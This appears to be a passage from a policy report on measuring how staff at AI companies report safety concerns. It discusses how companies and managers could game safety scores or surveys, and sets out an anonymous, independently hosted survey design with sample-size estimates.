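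Companies may also try to raise a published score by writing better promises without changing what they do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' written plans for managing severe risks and gave them between 8 and 34 percent. They argue that public scores can push companies to do better, and calculate that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would score 54 percent. But they acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what a company does.

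A staff survey is harder to manipulate, but managers could still distort it. In the invented company, 110 people saw a concern and didn't report it. If managers persuaded 50 of them to answer that they had seen nothing, the reporting rate would rise from 45 to 60 percent (90 of 150) with no extra reports. Publishing the number of people at every stage would help, because readers would notice the sudden fall in the number with concerns. The survey's organisers could also compare the number of people who say they reported with the company's records. Regulators should avoid tying fines to the score, since that would give managers a stronger reason to interfere.

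### What a better survey would look like

A university or a public statistics office would be a better host for a survey of AI professionals than an AI company or a campaign group. AIWI's survey with Coventry University comes closest to this arrangement, but the organisers have to find respondents through their own contacts. If the companies cooperated, a host could invite all their workers, including contractors, or a random sample of them. US nuclear plants provided staff lists for this purpose, and a regulator could ask frontier developers to do the same.

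The host also has to verify that respondents work at the company without learning who they are. It could print codes that each allow one response, shuffle them in sealed envelopes, and have its own staff hand one to each person on the list. A code would show that its holder was on the list, but neither the host nor the company would know who had which code. An employee could still give her code away, though a few such cases would hardly change the results.

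The questions should stay the same every year and follow a concern in order:

- In the past 12 months, did you see anything at work that you believed could cause serious harm?
- Did you know of a channel for reporting it?
- Did you report it?
- Did you get a reply that gave reasons?
- Did anyone treat you worse because you reported it?

The host should ask people who did not report a yes-or-no question about each possible reason, including doubt that anyone would act and uncertainty about whether the problem was serious. For the question on retaliation, it could use a form of randomised response if enough people take part. It could also ask respondents to choose a broad severity category for their concern instead of describing it.

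For each company, the host should publish how many people it invited, how many started the survey and how many finished it. Staff lists would let it check whether safety teams or junior staff answered less often than others. It should also show how much the results could change if people who did not answer had different experiences from those who did, and withhold results for groups so small that someone could be identified.

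Repeating a survey every year would show change, but only if enough people take part. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the reporting rate from 45 to 55 percent, a survey that samples a large workforce would need answers from about 390 people with a concern in each of the two years. Few developers could supply that many, so the host might have to combine several companies or several years. Larger changes could be detected with fewer responses.
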